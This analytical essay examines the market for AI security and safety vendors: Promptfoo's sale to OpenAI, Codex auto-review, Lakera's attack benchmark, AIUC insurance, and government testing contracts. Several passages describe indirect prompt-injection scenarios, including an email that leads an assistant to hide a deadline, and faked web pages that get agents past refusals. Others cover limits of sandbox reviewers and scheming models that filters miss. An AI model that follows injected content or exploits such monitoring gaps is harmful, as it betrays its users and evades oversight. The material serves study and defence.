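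On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it was acquiring Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source version. Neither side disclosed the price. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo said the deal would give them more resources and access to research on the models themselves.

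Promptfoo shows that a startup can avoid depending on labs for revenue and still end up owned by one. Its popularity with deployers may have made the acquisition more likely, because OpenAI wanted to sell agents to the same companies. But the acquisitions of Lakera and Promptfoo don't show that either startup was failing, or that it would have done better with labs as its main customers. Goodfire, which worked mostly with specialist developers, also attracted OpenAI's interest.

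The sales do count against the idea that selling to deployers protects a vendor from commoditization, the loss of pricing power when a product becomes interchangeable, free or a feature of something larger. A bank is unlikely to build its own prompt filter, as a lab with hundreds of engineers might, but the company that already sells it security software can add one. Calcalist listed three similar purchases when Check Point bought Lakera: Cato Networks had bought Aim, SentinelOne had bought Prompt Security and Tenable had bought Apex. SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* adds that CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Pangea on the same day.

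Webster saw the market getting crowded. In December 2025 he said that the world's largest companies would choose their AI security products within about a year, so there was "no time to lose". Three months later he agreed to sell Promptfoo to OpenAI. A broad customer base protects a startup when one customer leaves, but it doesn't help much when a larger company bundles a similar product with something those customers already have.

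### Security features from the labs

Labs are now among these larger companies. On 7 March 2026, two days before OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, Dave Aitel of OpenAI invited members of a security mailing list to try Codex Security, which looks for exploitable flaws in a customer's code. Aitel (2026), in *OpenAI Codex Security*, said that ChatGPT business, enterprise, education and pro subscribers already had access. Codex Security competes more directly with code scanners and security consultants than with Lakera, but customers may pay for both products from the same security budget.

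OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a feature that overlaps with Lakera's checks on agents. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and websites it can reach. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a second agent reads a summary of the work so far and decides whether to allow it. This reviewer should refuse to let Codex send passwords to an untrusted destination, for example, or do serious, irreversible damage. If it refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex has to stop. A business can replace part of the standard policy with its own rules.

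Auto-review only checks actions that need permission to leave the sandbox, so it will miss harm an agent does inside it. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer makes mistakes and should complement other monitoring. These gaps leave some room for outside products such as Apollo's Watcher, but a customer that gets a reasonable reviewer with its coding agent may not look for a better one. Anthropic offers similar protection in Claude Code through auto mode, the feature that Apollo tested.

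The labs' models can also do some of this work without a special product. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, reported in September that cyber-defence was set to become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, told them that Modal already used the labs' models to partly replace expensive security consultants.

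Better models can reduce the value of an outside filter even if the lab never sells one. In the Dropbox example, a filter that makes its mistakes independently blocks another 13.5% of attacks when the model resists 85%. If a new model resists 95%, the same filter adds only 4.5%, a third as much. That may still be worth paying for at a bank, where one successful attack could be very expensive.

Labs don't win every one of these contests. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. Although OpenAI had far more money and a direct relationship with the customers, it kept the tool that a small outside team had built, but only after agreeing to buy the company.

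### Demand for neutral vendors

Haber argued against buying protection from the company that makes the model. "You can't be using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT," he told Goldman in 2024, explaining why Lakera trained its own models for the filter. One good technical reason to want an outsider is that a model and a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and OpenAI's auto-reviewer is itself a Codex agent.

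*Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies, makes a commercial version of the argument. It predicts that businesses using several labs' models may suspect Promptfoo of favouring OpenAI and choose a neutral vendor instead, but it doesn't show that customers have left. Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google and others, and its open-source licence lets customers inspect the code or maintain their own copy if they stop trusting OpenAI.

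A neutral vendor could also be more convenient. A company that uses coding agents from three labs might otherwise have to maintain three sets of rules and combine three sets of records. But Check Point isn't a frontier lab either, so it can be as neutral as a startup. Customers' wish for neutrality therefore protects startups much better against competition from labs than against competition from large security companies.

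Investors still think there is room for new companies. Riley (2026), in *Harmonic Security raises $50M to govern how employees use AI tools*, reported in October that Harmonic had more than 100 customers, over 90 staff and, with the new round, $76 million in total funding. Its software checks what employees send to AI tools and catches things like a working password pasted into a chat. Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, reported in November that Dante, which was less than a year old, traces what each workplace agent did and assigns each agent a human owner. Dante said its first paying customers were just arriving, so its funding is better evidence of investors' hopes than of demand.

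Harmonic's customers are stronger evidence, but its growth shows some of the pressures on such companies. It gets activity logs from Anthropic through an interface that Anthropic controls, so it depends on a lab even though it sells to deployers. It has also added a service that shows managers which uses of AI are worthwhile. This may well be useful to customers, but it has little to do with safety, and it looks like a mild case of the sideways pull that Marius Hobbhahn described.

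### What the products catch

OpenAI says Promptfoo's tests will help Frontier's customers find prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, tool misuse, and agents that break company policy. Most of these problems matter to businesses today, and some could contribute to a catastrophe. An attacker who took over an agent with access to a power company's controls or a lab's research code could do far more damage than one who tricked a customer service bot.

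These products are much less useful against a model that is secretly working towards its own goals. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, defines a vulnerability as something an attacker can exploit by controlling part of what the model reads. A scheming model can cause harm without an attacker, and it may look normal to a filter trained on millions of attempts by people to trick a chatbot.

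Check Point's agent controls also include a list of tools an agent may or may not use. Like other access controls, this list should meet Hobbhahn's transfer condition better than the filters do, if the software enforcing it is secure.

### How findings reach developers

Lakera did try to influence the companies that build models. In one study, Bazinska and colleagues invented ten applications, such as a coding assistant, and gave each three levels of defence. They isolated the moment when an attack reaches the model, so they didn't have to build and run a whole agent every time. Then 947 people recruited for a new version of Gandalf made 194,331 different attacks on the applications, of which 10,935 succeeded.

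The researchers selected 210 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 34 models. They ran 21 attacks on each of the 30 combinations of application and defence, five times each, for a total of 3,150 attempts per model. A model's vulnerability score was the average success of these attempts, from 0 to 1.

Larger models were not meaningfully more secure, and the most secure was a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning before answering usually made models more secure, except the very smallest. Newer and more capable models also tended to do better, but the two most capable in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th. The study may somewhat overstate the security of newer models, because players developed the attacks against seven mostly older ones, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the new model.

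The researchers said they were contacting the affected developers before releasing the attacks so the developers could fix their models. They also kept the strongest attacks out of the public data, partly to prevent developers from training their models to pass this particular test. There seems to be no public record of a lab changing a model because of the study. But a published ranking can also affect labs through their customers, since a bank choosing between two similar models might prefer the more secure one. Irregular's private reports can't influence customers this way, although Irregular tests models before their release.

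Dante's tests suggest another way that companies selling to deployers could help. Dante found that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would sometimes do tasks they normally refused, because they treated faked web pages as real permission. All four developers could use that finding, and Dante got it without any lab's consent. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that released models share, but a lab can't rely on them to decide whether to release its next model.

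### Testing more capable models

Lakera's way of collecting attacks may not work for much longer. Bazinska and colleagues warn that relying on human volunteers could reach its limits once AI systems become powerful enough. If people can no longer find a model's weaknesses, a game with millions of players will produce many failed attacks and very little information. At the time of the study, the researchers thought automated attacks were too weak for their purposes, but they designed the benchmark so that automated attackers could use it later.

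Promptfoo's approach should adapt more easily, because it already uses AI to find and refine attacks. But Webster expected that testing an application only from the outside would get harder as agents began to direct other agents. He wanted customers to record more of what happened inside their applications and use those records to design better tests. A lab could use the same approach on its internal agents, where a failure might matter much more.

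Promptfoo's team is in a better position to try this now than when it was independent. It could work with OpenAI's unreleased models and the people who train them, which was part of its founders' stated reason for selling. However, OpenAI's announced plans for Promptfoo concern the Frontier platform and its business customers. If the team stays on that work, it will have joined a lab without gaining much influence over the lab's most dangerous models.

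## AIUC and insurance for companies that deploy AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents and arranges insurance against losses from their mistakes. It sells to companies that deploy agents, as Lakera and Promptfoo did with their security software. A deployer can show AIUC's certificate to customers who wonder whether its agent is safe.

Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani founded AIUC. Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire and sits on the board of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Dattani previously worked at McKinsey and METR. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman's firm NFDG led the $15 million seed round and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. Citing a podcast interview with Kvist, Neely wrote in *AIUC $40m* (September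 2026) that the company had raised $40 million. Neely didn't say whether this included the seed round.

### The standard and the tests

AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC revises them every quarter.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. AIUC-1 lists specific safeguards against them, such as filters that check an agent's answers against source material, and requires the agent to pass tests. Cristian Trout, the lead author, and two co-authors work for AIUC. They disclose this conflict, and the other co-authors take no position on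 whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals.

The audit firm Schellman describes three steps to certification. AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and software. It then attacks the working agent to see whether the agent hallucinates, leaks data, misuses its tools or falls for prompt injection. Finally, an outside auditor such as Schellman or BSI examines the evidence. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with good AI governance may finish in five to ten weeks.

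AIUC writes the standard, helps the customer meet it, runs the technical tests and arranges the insurance. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, but the test results that should best predict losses come from AIUC. AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's credit ratings. That precedent is awkward because banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed.

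AIUC answers that somebody loses money if its tests are too lenient. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, say that with insurance behind the tests, "the tester has skin in the game". Whether that is true depends on who pays the claims.

### Who pays and who carries the risk

The company that makes or sells the agent pays for certification and insurance. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* says that AIUC insures AI companies so they can protect their business customers. Its policies cover up to $50 million in losses. AIUC says "the world's most trusted insurers" back these policies, but it doesn't name any. The podcast notes mention Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks.

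If those insurers carry most of the risk, they lose money from a careless test before AIUC does. AIUC would still have a strong reason to test well, because insurers could stop working with it after a run of bad claims. There seems to be no public information on how much of a loss, if any, AIUC would pay itself.

In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents and had just raised $500 million. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs co-founder Mati Staniszewski said certification would help companies deploy the agents with confidence. That is a sensible commercial reason to buy certification. AIUC doesn't appear to have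 published how many companies it has insured or what claims they have made.

Other insurers help create demand for AIUC's cover when they refuse to insure AI. Trout and colleagues say that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional terms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own. US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms, so a chatbot's mistake that a deployer's old policy might have covered may not be covered by its new one.

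AIUC also has competitors for these customers. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in November that Cowbell was selling cover to small and medium-sized firms as the exclusions spread. A month earlier, Harbor had raised $10 million to combine insurance with real-time measurement of agents' risks, according to *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* (Disrupts).

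Competition among insurers may weaken testing, even if it benefits customers. Trout and colleagues describe how cyber insurers competing for business found it hard to insist on security measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Ransomware attacks then surged in 2020 and 2021, and premiums rose abruptly. If AIUC demands weeks of preparation, many companies will prefer a rival that accepts a short questionnaire.

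### Why insurers might improve safety

Unlike a lab that pays for an evaluation, an insurer loses money if a favourable report turns out to be wrong. For this reason, *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that insurance could make safety-washing less appealing.

Insurers have influenced manufacturers before. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that might start fires. Car insurers later set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings without needing carmakers as customers. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes prompted by the ratings.

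Something similar could happen with AI. Insurers with thousands of policies could compare how often agents fail on each lab's models, then charge deployers less for using the safer models. Deployers would have a reason to switch, and a lab with an unreliable model would lose sales. AIUC could then influence labs without selling them anything, but only if premiums reflect real differences in safety and deployers can put pressure on labs.

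### Premiums and test results

Setting insurance prices by test results is more of a plan than an established practice in the wider market. AIUC said at its launch that its terms depended on audit results, with safer systems getting better terms (TechIntelPro). It may well do this, but it doesn't seem to have published its rates or an example of a customer whose premium fell after a better test. A year after the launch, Trout and colleagues were still recommending that insurers use test scores to set prices. In November 2026 the broker Lockton warned only that autonomous transactions "could prompt" different pricing, according to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026).

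Trout and colleagues propose a formula for setting premiums. The insurer multiplies the average cost of a failure by its probability per use and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the type of system, the industry and the risk of many customers having failures at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin.

As an invented example, suppose a company's agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 causes a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. With a 20% margin and no other adjustments, the annual premium is $200,000 / 0.8, or $250,000. A fix that halves the failure rate would cut the premium to $125,000, so it would save the company money if it cost less than $125,000 a year. An insurer could therefore reward safety without understanding much about how the model works.

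A failure rate that low is hard to measure. If an agent gets through 3,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, a statistician can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million, 100 times as many as in the example. AIUC's thousands of simulated attacks can expose a badly protected agent, but they can't easily distinguish a good one from an excellent one. They also don't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because most customers aren't trying to break it.

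### Loss data

Insurers would normally fill this gap with records of past claims, but they have few for AI agents, and public databases of AI incidents rarely include the dollar costs insurers need. AIUC's own analysis found that reported incidents grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

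The worst losses seem to be growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Data from old insurance claims also goes out of date quickly when customers replace their models every few months.

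Insurers can price a risk even when data is scarce. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be within the right order of magnitude. A government report from the time estimated one per 20,000. But a reactor changes much less in a decade than an AI agent does in a year, and the nuclear insurers also employed engineers who inspected the plants.

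Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and the evidence from it is mixed. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made those businesses safer, or safer businesses may have been more likely to buy insurance. *Operational Agency* (2026), a hopeful legal paper on AI liability insurance, cites research showing that cyber insurers struggled to identify which security measures worked best, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. Insurers should learn more from AIUC's technical tests than from a questionnaire, but nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause fewer losses.

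### Pressure on the labs

There seems to be no public case of a lab changing a model, or disclosing more about one, because of an insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has co-authors who work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests some interest but doesn't commit either company to anything.

Deployers have few labs to choose from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses deploy. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, so they could probably switch if one lab's models became much more expensive to insure. But a small discount on insurance is unlikely to persuade a company to give up the model that does its work best.

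A more serious problem is that Trout and colleagues themselves recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. This is prudent, since an insurer with 1,000 policies of $50 million each could otherwise owe $50 billion. But an insurer that doesn't pay when a lab's model is at fault has little financial reason to press the lab for a better one, and deployers would bear those losses themselves.

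AIUC-1 has the same gap. It applies to companies that deploy agents and has no controls for the labs that supply their models. To meet its requirements on catastrophic misuse, companies need only "implement or document guardrails". Because of the "or", a company may be able to comply by describing the protections its model already has, without adding any.

Insurers might also end up depending on labs. Trout and colleagues hope labs will eventually give insurers data on how customers use their models, including which safeguards customers have switched off and how often the lab blocks their requests. This data would make insurance cheaper for small firms, but a lab could later stop supplying it.

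An insurer benefits from learning about a failure privately and fixing it, but it may not want the public to know what went wrong, because publishing the details could lead to more claims. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

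### The policy limit

To illustrate the problem with capped cover, suppose an insurer sells a $50 million policy to a company whose agent could cause either a $50 million accident or a $50 billion one. The insurer would lose $50 million in either case. Suppose also that each accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year, and the company can afford to halve only one of those chances.

| Accident prevented | Expected saving to the insurer | Expected saving to society |
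|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $50 billion | $25,000 | $25 million |

The insurer has no financial reason to prefer the measure that is worth 1,000 times as much to society. It will recommend preventing the smaller accident if that is even slightly cheaper. A higher policy limit would help, but even a $1 billion policy would cover only 2% of the larger loss.

Trout and colleagues think cover for large companies could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters that cost more than $50 billion, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or the loss of control of an advanced system.

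The policies also don't cover what labs do with their own models before release. The break-ins during Irregular's tests involved no deployer, so even an insurer that covered every business using Claude would have had no contractual right to inspect those tests.

An earlier paper, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), raises a further doubt about AIUC's market. Insurers can reduce harm, but they can also increase it through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay. Trout finds much less potential for a net reduction in harm when risks are small or when accidents hurt a product's own customers, because the market already punishes the seller. If a voice agent keeps inventing refund policies, its maker will lose business with or without insurance. Insurers can contribute more where an accident would be catastrophic and would mostly hurt outsiders,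 but AIUC's current cover does least for such accidents.

### Compulsory cover and public backstops

Trout would require a few major AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophic risks. He would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, and would bar labs from setting up their own insurers. He thinks a broader mandate that covered routine risks would work less well, and he doesn't expect the market to produce the narrower arrangement on its own.

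Nuclear power provides a model. In the US, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. If four frontier labs shared a layer of that size equally, an accident at one would cost each of them more than $3 billion, which would give them a strong reason to care about one another's safety.

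After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators formed a safety institute with peer inspections, which their mutual insurer rewarded with lower premiums. Serious incidents became much rarer. Labs might find this harder to copy, because they compete directly and their training methods are valuable secrets. They would also own the insurer that was supposed to discipline them, so they might agree to go easy on one another.

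A government backstop could lead private insurers to cover more of the risk, and the government could demand better security or more disclosure in return. But labs and their insurers would still pay nothing for losses beyond the industry's share, which is a version of the cap problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes this point about nuclear power, where a liability cap limits what a company owes without limiting the harm it can do.

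Compulsory insurance would still give outsiders some power they now lack. METR and Apollo need a lab's permission to inspect it. If a lab needed insurance to operate, an insurer could refuse to cover it until inspectors had seen its training runs and internal models. A safety startup could then work for the insurer, with much better access than AIUC gets from insuring deployers.

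## Government institutes as customers

A government can pay for safety work on frontier models without earning anything from the labs that make them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the best evidence of what this work is worth to vendors, because it tests models before release and its parent department publishes its contracts.

### What the UK institute buys

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would get £240 million from the government's June 2025 spending plans. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026.

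The institute does much of its testing itself. AISI said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. It was trying out a process that began with automated tests, which took a week or two including the report. Worrying or surprising results would lead to manual attacks, and the most serious cases would get several weeks of work by experts.

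AISI also buys tests and expertise from outside. In July 2025, DSIT awarded the contract *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) to Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit. The contract was worth £5 million, twice the department's first estimate. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for only 20%, which favours expert suppliers over cheap ones. But if all 18 bidders had an equal chance, each bid had an expected value of about £278,000, before the cost of writing it.

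An earlier contract made it easier for small suppliers to sell to AISI. AISI (2025) wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests for dangerous capabilities, so it set up a fund to buy them from outsiders. Under the contract, *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, DSIT paid Smarter Society £2.3 million to run the fund from October 2024 to March 2025. That sum probably included payments to the people who wrote the tests, since it would be a lot for five months of administration alone.

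Other contracts were smaller. DSIT paid the AI consultancy Faculty £298,630 under *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) to improve AISI's understanding of how attackers might get past a model's safeguards. DSIT (2026) spent £348,959 on methods for spotting risks as advanced AI enters critical infrastructure, and DSIT's *CNI Monitoring* lists the supplier as RAND Europe, a nonprofit policy institute. In early 2024, DSIT (2024) paid Turing Innovations, the trading arm of the Alan Turing Institute, £107,167 for human experts to help attack models.

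Most of these suppliers are nonprofits or established consultancies, and most of the contracts pay for people's time. The five contracts described here were awarded over two years and total about £8.1 million, or very roughly $10 million. AISI has signed others, but a startup that needed $10 million a year would have fallen well short even if it had won all five. All but the Rethink Priorities contract lasted only three and a half to six months, which is too short to justify hiring a permanent team.

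### The European tender

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has less to spend but offers longer contracts. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described the office's plan to hire outside contractors for €9.08 million, divided into six lots. The largest, for €2 million, covers the use of AI in cyberattacks. The lots for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for loss of control of AI are worth €1.8 million each, and those for harmful manipulation and for broader social risks are worth €1.2 million each. The last, for €1.08 million, covers software to test AI agents.

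*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced in February that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the governance group SaferAI, and the consortium also has three subcontractors. They will hold workshops on how a model could contribute to a disaster, decide which abilities should cause alarm, and test models for those abilities. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* says the consultancy is working on the social risks lot.

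If the six organisations in FAR.AI's group shared €1.8 million equally over three years, each would get €100,000 a year, enough for perhaps one researcher. A company could hardly cover its costs with that, but it could sell the same expertise again. SecureBio (2026) called the EU contract its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI, the US government institute. Part of its work is to fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the EU's system.

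The AI Office also has legal powers that AISI lacks. According to the European Commission's tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models to investigate serious risks. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce those risks or restrict the model's availability. FAR.AI's consortium therefore works for a customer that can act on its findings even if a lab objects. Its €1.8 million contract could give it a lot of influence, though there is no public case yet of the Commission restricting a model because of a contractor's test.

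### The US centre's agreements

CAISI gets most of its access to models through agreements with developers. It signed its first research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. These let the government test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

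The US centre, CAISI, can offer vendors very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Even if CAISI spent half of that on outside suppliers, which is surely too high an estimate, it would have $5 million for all of them. SecureBio's contract shows that CAISI buys some specialist tests, but a vendor would mostly value it as a reference or a source of access.

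### Gray Swan's competitions

The red-teaming company Gray Swan's work with the UK's AISI is closer to a shared service for the industry. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and AISI, the sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs entered several models they had not yet released. Software judged the attacks first, and the UK and US institutes coordinated the judging and supplied human experts for difficult appeals.

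A second contest, in late 2025, focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the emails, files or web pages that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios that Gray Swan designed with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

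The attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether it hid the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on each question to succeed. Gray Swan gave the models random names, so participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

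| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Every model in the second contest failed against at least some attacks. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more secure, if at all. Even a 0.5% rate is a concern for a product that reads millions of emails. If each attempt has an independent one in 200 chance, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would usually succeed less often, because contest participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

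Gray Swan gave each partner lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. AISI and CAISI received the full data. The public got the test software and 95 attacks on an open-weight Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model. This is a sensible compromise, since publishing the rest would have given criminals working attacks. It also means only Gray Swan and the two institutes can compare every lab's weaknesses in detail.

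The prizes in the second contest came to less than $5 for each successful attack. That figure leaves out Gray Swan's staff and the cost of running the models, but a lab would struggle to find so many different attacks as cheaply by hiring experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, records five more rounds between January and August 2026, and another Gray Swan contest that Reflection was helping to sponsor. Gray Swan has therefore turned a project with a public partner into repeated work with the labs. Outsiders can't tell how much of this Gray Swan owes to AISI, or how much AISI paid towards it.

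### Zico Kolter's two roles

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model the panel considers unsafe. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, named Kolter chair of the committee again in September 2026.

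Both roles are public. When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, the company said he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a 2025 speaker biography, lists both positions. But the paper on the second contest lists him as a senior author affiliated only with Gray Swan. A reader wouldn't learn from the author list that one of the people responsible for comparing OpenAI's models with their rivals also sits on OpenAI's board.

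If Gray Swan found a serious weakness in an OpenAI model just before its release, Kolter might have to judge his own company's evidence, and a decision to stop the release could annoy one of Gray Swan's sponsors. OpenAI might also find it awkward to replace Gray Swan with a competitor. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and OpenAI has good reason to want someone on its committee who knows how to break models. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule on when Kolter must step aside.

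When Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, the announcement said that in his government job he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. This deals with the conflict clearly, but it deprives a small government centre of a leading expert's help with its main work. A similar statement about Kolter and Gray Swan would take two sentences.

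AISI's involvement makes the contest results easier to trust. The institute helped design the scenarios and holds the full data, so it could check whether Gray Swan had treated OpenAI's models more gently. It could also check whether co-authorship affected the ranking, since Anthropic, whose model did best, had three co-authors on the paper and Google, whose model did worst, had none. Co-authorship probably had no effect, because participants attacked the models without knowing who made them.

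### How independent the institutes are

AISI sells no models, so it has no sales to lose if a test goes badly for a lab. It also has access to some unreleased models, which vendors usually lack. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. A vendor working for AISI might share that access, or at least write tests that AISI runs for it, without signing anything with Anthropic.

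But AISI has this access because labs agree to it, which supports Gabriel Alfour's view that the institute depends on the labs. If a harsh report led a lab to withdraw, AISI's contractors would also lose access to that lab's models. The EU's legal powers make its AI Office less dependent on labs, which benefits the office's contractors.

Labs are also starting to support public safety work. The October package that gave AISI its extra £120 million included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits. Credits cost a lab less than their list price, so these figures overstate the labs' share. Still, officials who rely on the credits may hesitate to challenge either company. In the US, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That may be good policy, but it is odd for one of a regulator's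 main advocates to be a company it would probably regulate.

Politics is a more immediate risk for a vendor. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The Associated Press then reported that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the administration might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and a startup with CAISI as its main customer would have had to deal with a new director every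 few months.

The UK has been steadier, but its priorities have also changed. In a February letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's earlier priorities had also included whether models could manipulate people's beliefs or harm them psychologically. A vendor that tested hacking skills could expect more work after the change, but one that specialised in testing for manipulation or psychological harm would have had reason to worry.

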